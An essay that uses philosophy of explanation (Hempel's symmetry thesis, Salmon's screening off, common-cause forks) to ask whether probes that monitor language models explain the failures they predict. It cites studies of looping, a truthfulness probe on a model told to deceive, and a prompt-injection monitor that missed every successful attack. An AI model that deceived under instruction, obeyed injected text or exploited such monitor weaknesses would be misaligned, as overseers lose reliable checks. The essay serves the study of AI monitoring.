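# Whether predictive indicators of a system's behaviour can explain that behaviour

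## Explanation, prediction and the signals that monitor AI systems

A predictive indicator is a variable whose value helps to predict an outcome, whatever the reason for the link between them. The standard example is a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but, according to most philosophers, does not explain it. Engineers now use indicators to predict failures in AI systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to production deployments of its Gemini models. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have debated versions of the question of whether an indicator that predicts what a system will do can also explain why the system does it.

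Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and sometimes they fall into a loop, repeating the same passage until they reach the maximum length. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained probes to raise an alarm before such a loop begins. On two of the three models they tested, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop's first token, depending on the model and the probe. If a probe raises an alarm and the model starts to loop a couple of hundred tokens later, does the correct prediction tell us why the model looped?

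A probe can predict that a model will loop without identifying the cause, even though it reads the model's internal state, where the cause presumably lies. Similarly, a blood test can predict an illness by measuring a substance that does the patient no harm. Whether such a prediction also explains the behaviour depends on what an explanation is, and one influential account treats explanation and prediction as almost the same thing.

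### The deductive-nomological model

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim argued that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. This is called the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, meaning "law".

Their first example is a thermometer. Plunge a mercury thermometer into hot water and the mercury column drops for a moment before it climbs. Why? The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room, so its surface sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. Some of the statements in this account report particular facts: the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water. Others state laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Hempel and Oppenheim call all these statements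 together the explanans. The explanandum is the fact that needs explaining, here the drop and the rise. The schema is:

- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
- therefore E (the explanandum)

They consider an explanation sound only if E follows logically from the explanans, the deduction needs the laws, observation could in principle test the explanans, and every statement in the explanans is true.

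Hempel's account of explanation depends on what counts as a law. His *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) compares the generalisation that every gas expands when warmed at constant pressure with the generalisation that every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald. Both might be true, but only the generalisation about gases explains its instances. It also supports the claim that the oxygen in a particular cylinder would have expanded if someone had warmed it at constant pressure, whereas the one about the board gives no reason to think that a man with a full head of hair would have lost it by joining. Hempel admitted that he could not say exactly what makes a generalisation a law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports that no account has won general acceptance since.

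Many useful generalisations have exceptions, and for these Hempel added a probabilistic counterpart, the inductive-statistical model. For example, John Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin cures a high proportion of such infections but not all, so the law and the facts make his recovery very likely without entailing it. For Hempel, that is enough to explain the recovery. If the chance of recovery on penicillin were low, the same facts would not explain it, even if Jones recovered. Both models rest on the idea that an explanation shows that the event should have been expected given the laws, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon later called "nomic expectability".

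### The symmetry thesis

If explaining an event means showing that one should have expected it, an explanation is nearly a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim drew this conclusion. They held that the difference is pragmatic, since the same argument from facts and laws is an explanation if someone supplies it after the event and a prediction if someone uses it to derive the event beforehand.

This is the symmetry thesis, and Hempel later split it into two claims:

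- Every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction.
- Every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

One can accept either claim and reject the other. That explanations are potential predictions is nearly trivial for the deductive-nomological model, because if the explanans entails the event, anyone who had the explanans in time could have predicted it. The claim still matters because it implies that many everyday explanations are incomplete. For example, people say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this explanation must be incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

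The claim that predictions are potential explanations is much bolder than the claim that explanations are potential predictions. It implies that any good enough grounds for predicting an event will also explain the event once it has happened. Hempel defended the step from explanation to prediction but left open the step from prediction to explanation. The case of the looping model concerns only the second step. Nobody disputes that the probe predicted the loop, but it is unclear whether that success helps explain why the loop happened.

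In Hempel's schema, the law would be that responses which set off the alarm usually go on to loop, and the particular fact would be that this response set it off. De Negri and colleagues report most of their results at a setting that lets at most 5% of healthy responses in the calibration data raise an alarm, and only a few percent of all responses loop. Suppose 3 responses in 100 loop, the probe catches every one, and 5% of healthy responses raise a false alarm. Then there are nearly 5 false alarms for every 3 true ones, and a response that sets off the alarm has about a 38% chance of looping. That is much higher than 3%, but a loop is still less likely than not, so the alarm does not explain it on the inductive-statistical model. If a stricter threshold cuts false alarms to 1% of healthy responses and the probe still catches every loop, the chance rises to about 76%. Changing the threshold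 therefore brings the alarm much closer to Hempel's requirement, even though the probe, the numbers it reads inside the model and the cause of the loop all stay the same.

A defender of Hempel can reply that high probability is not sufficient, because the generalisation about alarms must also be a law, and perhaps it is more like the generalisation about the school board. It seems right to ask whether a healthy response would have looped if someone had set off the alarm during it. But the answer depends on how the alarm and the loop come to be connected, and Hempel's schema has no place for that information.

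Such difficulties led many philosophers to treat explanation without reference to prediction. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas observed that philosophers had largely left prediction out of the debate for forty years, and thought this was a mistake. She proposes that explanations are tools that help people generate new predictions. Her view links explanation to prediction without reviving the symmetry thesis or implying that every good predictor explains.

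### Why an indicator predicts

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle about where correlations come from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out. Suppose that two events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). Then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier factor causes both. Philosophers dispute whether the principle holds everywhere, and quantum mechanics supplies the best-known trouble. For present purposes it gives a useful map of the ways in which an indicator can come to predict an outcome:

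- indicator → outcome
- outcome, or an early stage of it → indicator
- indicator ← common cause → outcome

Ice on a road predicts accidents because it causes them, so citing this indicator partly explains an accident.

In the looping models, the behaviour causes the indicator. Every loop in the data of De Negri and colleagues runs to the length limit of 4,096 tokens, so a rule that flags any response reaching the limit separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. But the response is that long because it looped. A finished failure comes too late to produce an early warning, but an early stage of the failure can produce one, as when smouldering wires give off smoke before a fire breaks out.

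Reichenbach's theatre troupe is an example of a common cause. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants, and the food is bad on one night in ten. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. The leading lady therefore has a 17% chance of being ill on an average night, and a 43% chance if the leading man is ill. His illness is a useful indicator of hers even though it has no effect on her.

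The boundary between an early stage and a common cause is not sharp. If an early tendency to repeat leaves a trace in the model and also grows into the loop, the tendency could be called either the start of the failure or a common cause of the trace and the loop, but in both cases the trace itself does not cause the loop.

Any of these structures can support excellent predictions, so predictive success alone does not show which one is present. Interventions can help distinguish them. An intervention changes one variable from outside and affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. Salting the road reduces accidents, but curing the leading man does not make the leading lady better. Similarly, stopping every response at 1,000 tokens ensures that none triggers the 4,096-token rule, but it does not prevent a model from starting to loop before the cutoff.

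### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations; call the list at one layer and one token h. A linear probe turns h into a single score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each activation in h. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The term b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w defines a direction in activation space, and the score increases the further h extends in that direction.

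The weights come from labelled examples. De Negri and colleagues marked where each loop began, then labelled every token from 256 tokens before that point onwards as 1 and every other token as 0. They adjusted the weights until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. (Their probe also rescales the activations first.) This procedure favours any direction that separates the 1s from the 0s, whether or not the model uses that direction when it writes.

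A monitor is any procedure that tracks a running AI system's activations, text or actions and raises a warning. A probe becomes a monitor once someone adds a threshold and watches for scores that cross it.

Researchers commonly grade such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the definition as a probability. Draw one positive case at random, with score S⁺, and one negative case, with score S⁻. Then

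AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The 4,096-token rule has an almost perfect AUROC although it can never warn of anything. Gao describes a monitor for an AI agent under attack from instructions hidden in the material it reads. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee a usable alarm, let alone an explanation.

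A probe's score does not cause the failure it predicts, since an ordinary monitoring probe does not feed its score back into the model's computation. Any causal role must belong to the pattern in the activations that the score summarises. The activations and whatever the model writes next also always have a common cause, the text so far. Gao makes the related point that the activations are a fixed function of the input, so they add no information about the outcome for someone with the whole input and no limit on analysis. A probe may still make the information already in the input far easier to extract.

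De Negri and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes that also had small trained adjustments to the layers underneath. The model that writes the text has to stay as it is, so the second kind of probe needs a second pass of the text through the adjusted layers. The activations it reads never occur in the writing model and so cannot have caused that model's loops. Yet these probes were better predictors by one measure, flagging more than twice as large a share of the 256 tokens before a loop as ordinary probes did, largely because they were already flagging the responses that would loop long before the loop began. Their first alarm came before the loop only slightly more often than that of ordinary probes.

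### Steering and ablation

An ordinary probe does read numbers that the writing model uses, so its direction might matter to the behaviour. Researchers test this by changing h while the model runs and letting the computation carry on from the altered numbers. Let v be a direction of length 1. Steering adds a chosen amount α of that direction, and ablation removes whatever amount is there:

- steering: h′ = h + αv
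- ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

For a toy activation vector h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4).

Steering tests whether adding more of a direction is enough to change the model's behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. If steering along the probe's direction made healthy responses loop, and ablating it prevented loops in responses that would otherwise have looped, that would be good evidence that the direction is part of the cause. When v is the probe's own direction, ablating it always disables the probe, because w·h′ is then zero for every input and the score is constant. The evidence therefore has to come from a change in the model's behaviour.

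An intervention in the strict sense must affect the outcome only through the variable of interest, and neither ablation nor steering automatically meets that requirement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that ablation can leave some of the target information behind or damage other information. Steering can produce activations unlike any that the model produces by itself if the push is large enough.

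Null results need even more care. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing even though the model was using it. The intervention itself can also fail. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a steering experiment that checked for this by steering at the point where the model gives its answer, which should change the answer. The answer changed in none of the 400 items, so the researchers declared the experiment uninterpretable instead of concluding that the direction had no effect. A test can also miss an effect because the behaviour is already at its minimum or maximum. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model gave no truthful answers even before steering, so the test could have detected an increase in truthfulness but not a decrease.

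### What an alarm answers

Hempel distinguished "why" questions that ask for an explanation from those that ask for reasons to believe something. Some of the appeal of treating alarms as explanations comes from this ambiguity. If a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and someone asks why, they may want to know what will turn the storm, or only what the forecast is based on. A reason to believe that an event will occur need not explain it, although an explanation of the event also gives a reason to believe that it occurs.

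An alarm from a well-tested probe is a good reason to believe that a loop is coming, but it does not show that acting on the alarm will help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that intervening when a high-AUROC predictor forecast failure could make AI agents perform worse than not intervening.

The alarm sounded because simple arithmetic on the activations and the probe's weights gave a score above the threshold. This explains the alarm almost completely, but one can understand it fully and still not know why the loop occurred.

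In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that drive a probe's score also drive the model's behaviour. They used a truthfulness probe on a model that was answering "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Yet these probe-only features moved the probe's score almost five times as far as the shared ones did. They therefore explain much of this probe's score but little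 of the model's answers. Because the score adds the contributions of both groups, a high score does not show which group produced it.

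## The falling barometer and the storm

Some features move a truthfulness probe's score and barely affect the model's answers. Similarly, a barometer's needle responds to the weather but has no effect on it. The philosopher Michael Scriven brought the barometer into the debate about explanation in 1959, while discussing the symmetry thesis. A sudden drop in the reading is a very reliable sign of a coming storm. Scriven held that the drop does not explain the storm, because widespread atmospheric conditions cause the storm and the reading is only a symptom of them. He wrote that "the prediction requires only a correlation, the explanation more".

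The example is an obvious problem for Hempel's models. Salmon credited it to Scriven in *Statistical Explanation* (1971) and considered it as an objection to a model that Salmon himself had designed to correct what he saw as flaws in Hempel's.

### The statistical-relevance model

Salmon objected that Hempel's conditions let in irrelevant facts. Suppose John Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week of a dose of vitamin C, so under the inductive-statistical model the dose helps explain his recovery. But almost all colds clear up within a week without vitamin C too. The same problem arises with laws that have no exceptions. The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined someone casting a "dissolving spell" over table salt. Every sample of salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the dissolving follows deductively from a true generalisation,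 even though the spell contributes nothing.

Salmon therefore required the facts in an explanation to make a difference to the probability of the outcome. He put the question in the form "Why does this member of class A have property B?" Write P(B | C) for the probability of B given C. A factor C is statistically relevant to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

To explain the outcome, one divides A by relevant factors until no further division would change the probability of B inside any part. Salmon called such parts homogeneous. The divisions may not use the outcome itself, because "days with storms" would then always divide the days perfectly. The explanation gives the probability of B in each part and identifies the part the case belongs to. Salmon also forbade divisions by irrelevant factors, which excludes the vitamin C and the spell.

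An explanation of this kind is not an argument, and it need not make the outcome probable. Salmon imagined a game with two bent pennies that are used equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the overall probability of heads is 50%. Salmon held that if the penny that favours tails lands heads, naming the penny explains the result, even though it lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%. If the class of tosses with that penny is homogeneous, there is nothing more to find out. He thought it a prejudice to suppose that only probable events have explanations.

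This removes one oddity in Hempel's account. An alarm that raises the chance of a loop from 3% to 38% doesn't meet Hempel's requirement, but the same alarm with a stricter threshold can. On Salmon's model, the alarm is relevant at either threshold. But a symptom can also be highly relevant. Storms are fairly rare near Salmon's house. If we divide the days there into those on which the barometer suddenly falls and those on which it does not, storms are much more common in the first group, and each group is more homogeneous than the original class. The falling barometer therefore seems to explain the storm.

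### Screening off

Salmon's reply used an idea from Reichenbach. Let D be a drop in atmospheric pressure over the whole area, C a fall in the barometer's reading and B a storm. Suppose that the pressure drops on 10% of days. The barometer falls on 95% of those days and, because of some fault or disturbance, on 2% of the others. A storm comes on 80% of the days when the pressure drops and 5% of the others, and the barometer's errors are unrelated to the storms. Over 10,000 days, the expected numbers are as follows.

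| Type of day | Days | Storms | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drops, barometer falls | 950 | 760 | 0.80 |
| Pressure drops, barometer does not fall | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| No pressure drop, barometer falls | 180 | 9 | 0.05 |
| No pressure drop, barometer does not fall | 8,820 | 441 | 0.05 |

Storms come on 1,250 of the 10,000 days, so P(B) = 0.125. The barometer falls on 1,130 days, of which 769 bring a storm, so P(B | C) = 769/1,130, or about 0.68. A storm is therefore more than five times as likely on a day when the barometer falls as on an average day. But in the last column of the table, only the pressure makes a difference. On days when the pressure drops, the chance of a storm is 0.80 whether or not the barometer falls.

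Salmon's definition captures this pattern. D screens off C from B if

P(B | C and D) = P(B | D) ≠ P(B | C)

In the example, the chance of a storm is 0.80 given a drop in pressure, still 0.80 given both the drop and a falling needle, but 0.68 given the falling needle alone. The pressure therefore screens off the barometer. The barometer does not screen off the pressure, because learning of the drop after seeing the needle fall should raise the chance one assigns to a storm from 0.68 to 0.80. Salmon added the rule that when one factor screens off another, the explanation must use the first and discard the second, which "no longer has explanatory value". He thought that this ruled out the barometer as an explanation without any appeal to causation, since the definition of screening off mentions only probabilities.

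He also gave a way to measure how far a class is from being homogeneous. The score is the squared difference between the overall probability of a storm and the correct probability for each day, averaged over all days and multiplied by 4 to give a scale from 0 to 1. If pressure is the only relevant factor, the class of days in the example scores about 0.20. Dividing the days into two groups by the barometer lowers the average score within the groups to about 0.045, and dividing them by pressure lowers it to zero.

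Another test is to force the needle down. If someone does this on days picked at random, storms follow on 12.5% of those days, the same as before. The needle's fall goes with a 68% chance of a storm only when the weather moves it. In this example, screening off and tampering lead to the same conclusion about the barometer.

### What Salmon conceded in 1971

Later summaries of the example tend to omit two of Salmon's points. First, he was willing to grant "symptomatic explanations" genuine explanatory value as long as nobody knows that they cite only symptoms. Causal explanations replace them once available, because causes divide the class better. Second, he described a series of increasingly good bases for dividing days, each of which makes the one before it irrelevant. A fall in the barometer is a fairly good basis, but the instrument may be faulty. A drop in air pressure inside the house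 is better, but the house may be tightly sealed, or graduate students may be playing a joke. A widespread drop in pressure is better still.

The concession is hard to reconcile with the official model, which requires the parts to be homogeneous in fact. By that standard, the barometer never explained a storm, even when nobody knew better. Salmon did allow readers who found this too strict to accept parts that nobody yet knows how to divide further. On this version, an indicator can explain an outcome at one time and later stop explaining it, though neither the indicator nor the outcome has changed. It seems more natural to say that the symptom was a useful clue all along, and that people were mistaken if they took it for an explanation.

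Salmon still upheld a symmetry thesis, which has also been neglected. In his view, an explanation supplies "the best possible grounds we could have had" for a prediction of the event. It shows how likely the event was, and so at what odds one should have bet on it, even if the event was unlikely. This differs from Hempel's claim that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. The barometer reading supports an adequate prediction of the storm, but the atmospheric pressure supports a better one, to which the reading adds nothing.

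On the 1971 account, the barometer fails to explain the storm because it is only the second-best predictor. An explanation still consists of the right kind of predictive information. Salmon thought that someone who had all of this information would know every factor relevant to the outcome and exactly how strongly to expect it, and that no explanation could be asked to provide more.

### The flagpole and its shadow

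A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, with h = s × tan θ. Anyone who knows two of these quantities can calculate the third. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse. Salmon credited this example to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Here the indicator, the shadow, is an effect of what it indicates, as when a response reaches the length limit because the model has been looping.

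Screening off handles some cases less neatly than it handles the barometer. In Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe, bad food gives each of the two leads an 80% chance of falling ill, and both fall ill with probability 0.64. If the theatre cancels the performance only when both are ill, then hearing of a cancellation raises that probability to 1, even for someone who already knows about the food. The food therefore does not screen off the cancellation, and on the statistics alone, the cancellation would belong in the explanation of the illness.

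Salmon saw this and wrote that "experiment must be admitted" at this point. Someone can bring in substitutes so that the show goes on when both leads are ill, or cancel a performance when everyone is well. Once cancellations are controlled this way, they no longer indicate whether the leads are ill, and the food does screen them off. Similarly, a lamp or a mirror can remove the flagpole's shadow while the pole stays where it is. The argument works, but it requires Salmon to know what happens when somebody interferes, which goes beyond the frequencies people observe when they leave things alone.

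### What Laplace's demon lacks

Salmon soon gave up the idea that the best grounds for prediction amount to an explanation. His presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (Salmon 1978), began with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and can therefore calculate every past and future event. If an explanation were only the fullest basis for prediction, the demon would seem to be missing nothing.

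Salmon thought that Laplace's demon might be missing a good deal. The demon can calculate yesterday's eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon today, but those positions do not explain the eclipse. People also infer more about the past than about the future. From a newspaper report, a reader can work out many details of a car accident that nobody could have predicted an hour before it, but the report did not cause the accident. Explanation runs from earlier events to later ones, while inference often runs the other way. Salmon took this as a reason to doubt that explanations are inferences.

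Salmon's best example is the tides. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides vary with the position and phase of the moon. They could reliably predict high water from this regularity, and it was not an accident, so it had more claim to be a law than Hempel's generalisation about the school board. But the sailors admitted that they did not understand why the tides rise and fall, and Salmon thought they were right. Newton later explained the connection with gravity. The indicator in this case is tied to a real cause, because the moon pulls on the sea, but the correlation did not explain the tides by itself and needed its own explanation.

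In the address, Salmon said he no longer believed that a collection of statistically relevant factors gives a complete explanation, or "much of anything in the way of an explanation". In a note, he recalled his 1971 question about what more one could ask of an explanation, and offered the new paper as part of the answer. He now held that an explanation needs the relevant factors, their probabilities and a causal account of why those factors are relevant.

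Salmon illustrated this with soldiers who had watched an atomic bomb test, code-named Smokey, at close range in 1957. Doctors had found eight cases of leukaemia among 2,235 of them. A soldier's chance of the disease was below half of one per cent, so exposure to the blast did not make leukaemia probable, but it did make it more likely than in the general population. Under Salmon's 1971 account, that increase would have been enough for an explanation. In 1978 he also required a description of the physical process. Nuclear reactions in the bomb release radiation, which travels to the soldier and alters cells in his body so that leukaemia can develop later.

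### Conjunctive and interactive forks

For correlations that come from a common cause, Salmon turned to the structure that Reichenbach had called a conjunctive fork. With D as the cause and B and C as its effects, Reichenbach's conditions are:

- P(B and C | D) = P(B | D) × P(C | D)
- P(B and C | not D) = P(B | not D) × P(C | not D)
- P(B | D) > P(B | not D)
- P(C | D) > P(C | not D)

Under the first two conditions, B and C are independent once one knows whether D has happened. Under the other two, D makes each of them more likely. Reichenbach proved that the four together imply a correlation between B and C. The barometer example satisfies all four. When the pressure drops, a fall in the reading and a storm occur together with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and when it does not, with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Over all days they occur together 7.7% of the time, whereas two independent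 events with the same frequencies would coincide only 1.4% of the time, and the pressure accounts for the whole difference.

In *Conjunctive forks and temporally asymmetric inference*, Sober and Barrett (1992) distinguish two things that a common cause can explain. If two actors always eat together, their shared meals explain why their sick days coincide over the years, while bad food on Tuesday explains why both were ill that day. Similarly, barometers are useful for predicting storms because the needle and the weather both depend on air pressure, while a particular drop in pressure explains a particular storm. A good account of why an indicator works may therefore not identify what caused a particular outcome.

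Sober and Barrett also reject Reichenbach's principle that correlated events always have a common cause when neither causes the other. The price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen over roughly two centuries, each for its own reasons. High values of one therefore go with high values of the other. An indicator could predict well in this way for as long as both trends happened to last.

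Salmon accepted a different correction. Criticism from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had convinced him that some common causes do not screen off their effects from each other. His example was Compton scattering, in which a high-energy photon (a particle of light) strikes an electron. The photon comes away with less energy and the electron carries off the rest. Suppose that, given the collision, there is a probability of 0.1 that the photon leaves with a certain energy E₁, and a probability of 0.1 that the electron leaves with the matching energy E₂. If the collision screened off one result from the other, both would occur with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But energy is conserved, so each result occurs exactly when the other does, and the joint probability is 0.1. Salmon called this an interactive fork:

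P(B and C | D) > P(B | D) × P(C | D)

Someone who knows everything about the incoming photon assigns a 10% chance to the electron leaving with energy E₂. If they also measure the outgoing photon and find that its energy is E₁, they can be certain that the electron has energy E₂. The outgoing photon is a perfect indicator of the electron's energy and remains informative after we account for the common cause, but it does not cause the electron to have that energy.

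Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* (1980) gives a similar example from pool. A novice attempts a shot with an even chance of sinking the 8-ball. The balls lie so that if the 8-ball drops, the cue ball will roll into another pocket a moment later. Given the attempt, the cue ball has a 50% chance of going in, and this becomes 100% given that the 8-ball has also dropped. The 8-ball's fall comes first and predicts the cue ball's fall perfectly, and the attempt does not screen off the correlation between them, but the 8-ball's fall does not cause the cue ball to fall.

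Describing the common cause more finely restores screening off here. The motion of both balls just after they collide screens off the 8-ball's fall. Salmon admitted this but thought the description artificial, and he had chosen Compton scattering because he saw good reason to believe that no finer description would let anyone predict the two energies. Where a finer description does exist, the choice of D matters, since an indicator may seem to survive every screening factor only because nobody has described the common cause in enough detail.

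### Symptoms and remote causes

Interactive forks show that some symptoms pass the screening-off test. A more serious difficulty is that some genuine causes fail it. Suppose that a valve on a tank sometimes sticks open (C), that an open valve usually makes the pressure in the tank drop (D), and that a drop in pressure usually makes a pump shut down (B). The structure is now

C → D → B

whereas for the barometer it was

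C ← D → B

Suppose the valve, the tank and the pump follow the same table of 10,000 days as the barometer, the atmosphere and the storm. The valve sticks on 1,130 days, and the pump shuts down on 68% of those days. Given a drop in pressure, the chance of a shutdown is 0.80 whether or not the valve sticks. The pressure therefore screens off the valve from the shutdown, and by Salmon's rule the valve has no explanatory value. But an engineer would rightly look for the fault in the valve.

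The observed frequencies are the same in both cases, but interfering gives different results. If someone forces the barometer's needle down on a random day, the chance of a storm stays at 0.125. If someone forces the valve open on a random day, and this affects the pump only through the valve, the chance of a shutdown rises to 0.68.

The difficulty is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a common cause with two effects and a chain of three events imply the same relations of statistical relevance, so those relations leave the causal structure undetermined. They do rule some structures out. Sober and Barrett show that a common effect almost never screens off its causes from each other. Let w, x, y and z be the probabilities of an effect given both causes, only the first, only the second, and neither. The effect screens off one cause from the other only if

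wz/xy = P(first only) × P(second only) / [P(both) × P(neither)]

The left side of the equation depends on how strongly the causes act and the right side on how often they occur, and usually nothing keeps the two sides equal. An asbestos worker who smokes has the same chance of lung cancer however many other people smoke or work with asbestos, so any change in those numbers would make the two sides unequal. If D still screens off C from B while such frequencies vary, D is very unlikely to be a common effect of C and B, but it could be their common cause or a link in a causal chain between them.

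Salmon knew in 1971 that later causes screen off earlier ones. He described this as the usual structure of a causal process, in which one antecedent is relevant to an event until a later antecedent intervenes and makes it irrelevant. He hoped to use this pattern to show why causes explain effects and not the reverse. He does not seem to have noticed how badly it fits with a rule that denies explanatory value to whatever is screened off. One of his own cases shows the problem, since the measles virus screens off both a patient's spots, which are a symptom, and the patient's exposure to someone with measles, which is a cause.

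The philosopher Patrick Suppes used the order of events to distinguish remote causes from spurious ones. As Salmon reports, Suppes called an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one a prima facie cause. A prima facie cause is spurious if an event before it screens it off, as the atmospheric conditions do for the barometer reading. If the event that screens it off comes between it and the outcome, it is an indirect cause, which is still a cause. The sticking valve is an indirect cause because the pressure in the tank drops after the valve sticks.

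This helps if one can date the events and has measured the right ones. If there were a second barometer a hundred miles upwind, an approaching weather system would lower its reading first, then the local air pressure, and then the storm would arrive. If the local drop in pressure screens off the upwind reading from the storm, these three events have the same time order and statistics as the valve, the tank and the pump. Suppes's definition would then wrongly count the upwind reading as an indirect cause of the storm, unless the data included the weather system itself, which came before the reading and screens it off.

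In *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, Papineau (1978) instead kept the older view that a cause is part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for its effect, and that would not be sufficient if any condition were removed. A falling barometer fits that description because rain will follow if nobody has tampered with the barometer, there is enough water vapour in the air, and a few other conditions hold. But whenever those conditions hold, the air pressure has also dropped, and that drop is enough to bring the rain without the barometer, as it does in places that have none. Papineau said that the pressure "eclipses" the barometer.

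He then compared the barometer with the condensation of water vapour, which comes between the drop in pressure and the rain. Condensation eclipses the pressure, because it can produce rain without a preceding drop, for example when particles enter air that already holds too much moisture. By the same test, the drop in pressure would not count as a cause of rain. To avoid this result, Papineau defined a direct cause as one that nothing eclipses, and a causal ancestor as either a direct cause or a direct cause of a causal ancestor. The drop in pressure is a causal ancestor of the rain because it directly causes condensation, which directly causes rain. The barometer is not an ancestor, because it does not cause the drop in pressure.

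Papineau's distinction supplies what the screening-off rule lacked. But to decide whether C is a symptom or an ancestor, one has to know what produces D, and a table that records only C, D and B does not contain that information.

Papineau also objected to Salmon's whole approach. Statistical reasoning of this kind seems most convincing in medicine and social science, where the figures reflect incomplete knowledge of the causes, but Salmon's demand for homogeneous classes restricts it to cases where nothing relevant is left to know. Papineau held that an event that prior conditions don't determine has no explanation, although its probability may have one. On his view, nobody could explain why the bent penny landed heads if the toss really was a matter of chance.

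### When the better variable is also a symptom

We can use frequencies to rule out the barometer as a cause only because barometers are sometimes wrong. Suppose the needle fell on exactly the days when the pressure dropped. Then P(B | C), P(B | D) and P(B | C and D) would all be 0.80, and neither variable would screen off the other. The barometer would still not cause the storm, but the frequencies would no longer reveal this. Papineau discusses a similar case, in which a virus and a skin infection always occur together and a fever follows. He suggests that finding out whether the infection causes the fever requires a theory of the mechanisms, which lets us consider what would happen if one occurred without the other.

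A poor measurement of the common cause creates the opposite problem. Suppose that the only record of D comes from a second barometer, as accurate as the first and with its own independent errors. Given only that the second barometer has fallen, the chance of a storm is 68%. If the first has fallen too, the chance rises to almost 80%. The first barometer still helps predict the storm after one has "controlled for" the pressure, because the record of the pressure is imperfect. A careless analyst might conclude that the needle itself influences the storm.

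A variable that screens off two others may not be their cause. Salmon takes an example from Ellis Crasnow. Brown usually reaches the office at nine, but on some days he takes the 7:30 bus instead of the 8:30. On those days he finds fresh coffee waiting and a visitor ready to start work. These events satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions, with the early bus ride in the position of the common cause. But the bus ride causes neither the coffee nor the visit. Brown's secretary arranged the appointment by telephone the day before, and all three events follow from that call. The bus ride screens off the other two only because it is so closely correlated with the call.

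### Processes as well as probabilities

By 1980 Salmon thought that all these difficulties arose because Reichenbach and Suppes had tried to build causation out of probabilities relating separate events, and had left out what physically connects those events. He proposed to start from causal processes, which carry changes along with them. A moving car is a causal process because if it scrapes a wall, the scratch is still there a mile later. The car's shadow is not, because if it bends as it crosses a wall, it is straight again on the other side. On his account, a causal process must connect a cause to its effect.

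This deals with Crasnow's case, because processes lead from the telephone call to the coffee and to the visitor, but none leads from Brown's bus to either. It also deals with causes that make their effects less likely. In an example that Suppes reports from Deborah Rosen, a golfer's ball hits a tree branch and bounces into the hole. Hitting a branch makes a successful shot much less likely, so it would be a very poor indicator of success, but this time it was part of how the ball got there. For Salmon, the ball's continuous path shows this.

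A physical process linking an indicator to an outcome is not enough for an explanation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* describes an objection by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A billiard player leaves a spot of blue chalk on the ball, which carries both the chalk and its momentum across the table. Salmon's account of processes doesn't show why the momentum explains where the ball goes and the chalk does not. Similarly, a barometer's moving needle stirs a little air, so some faint physical process may well run from the instrument to the storm, but that wouldn't make the reading an explanation of the storm. The activations that a probe reads also usually have a route to the model's output, but that doesn't settle whether they made a difference to it.

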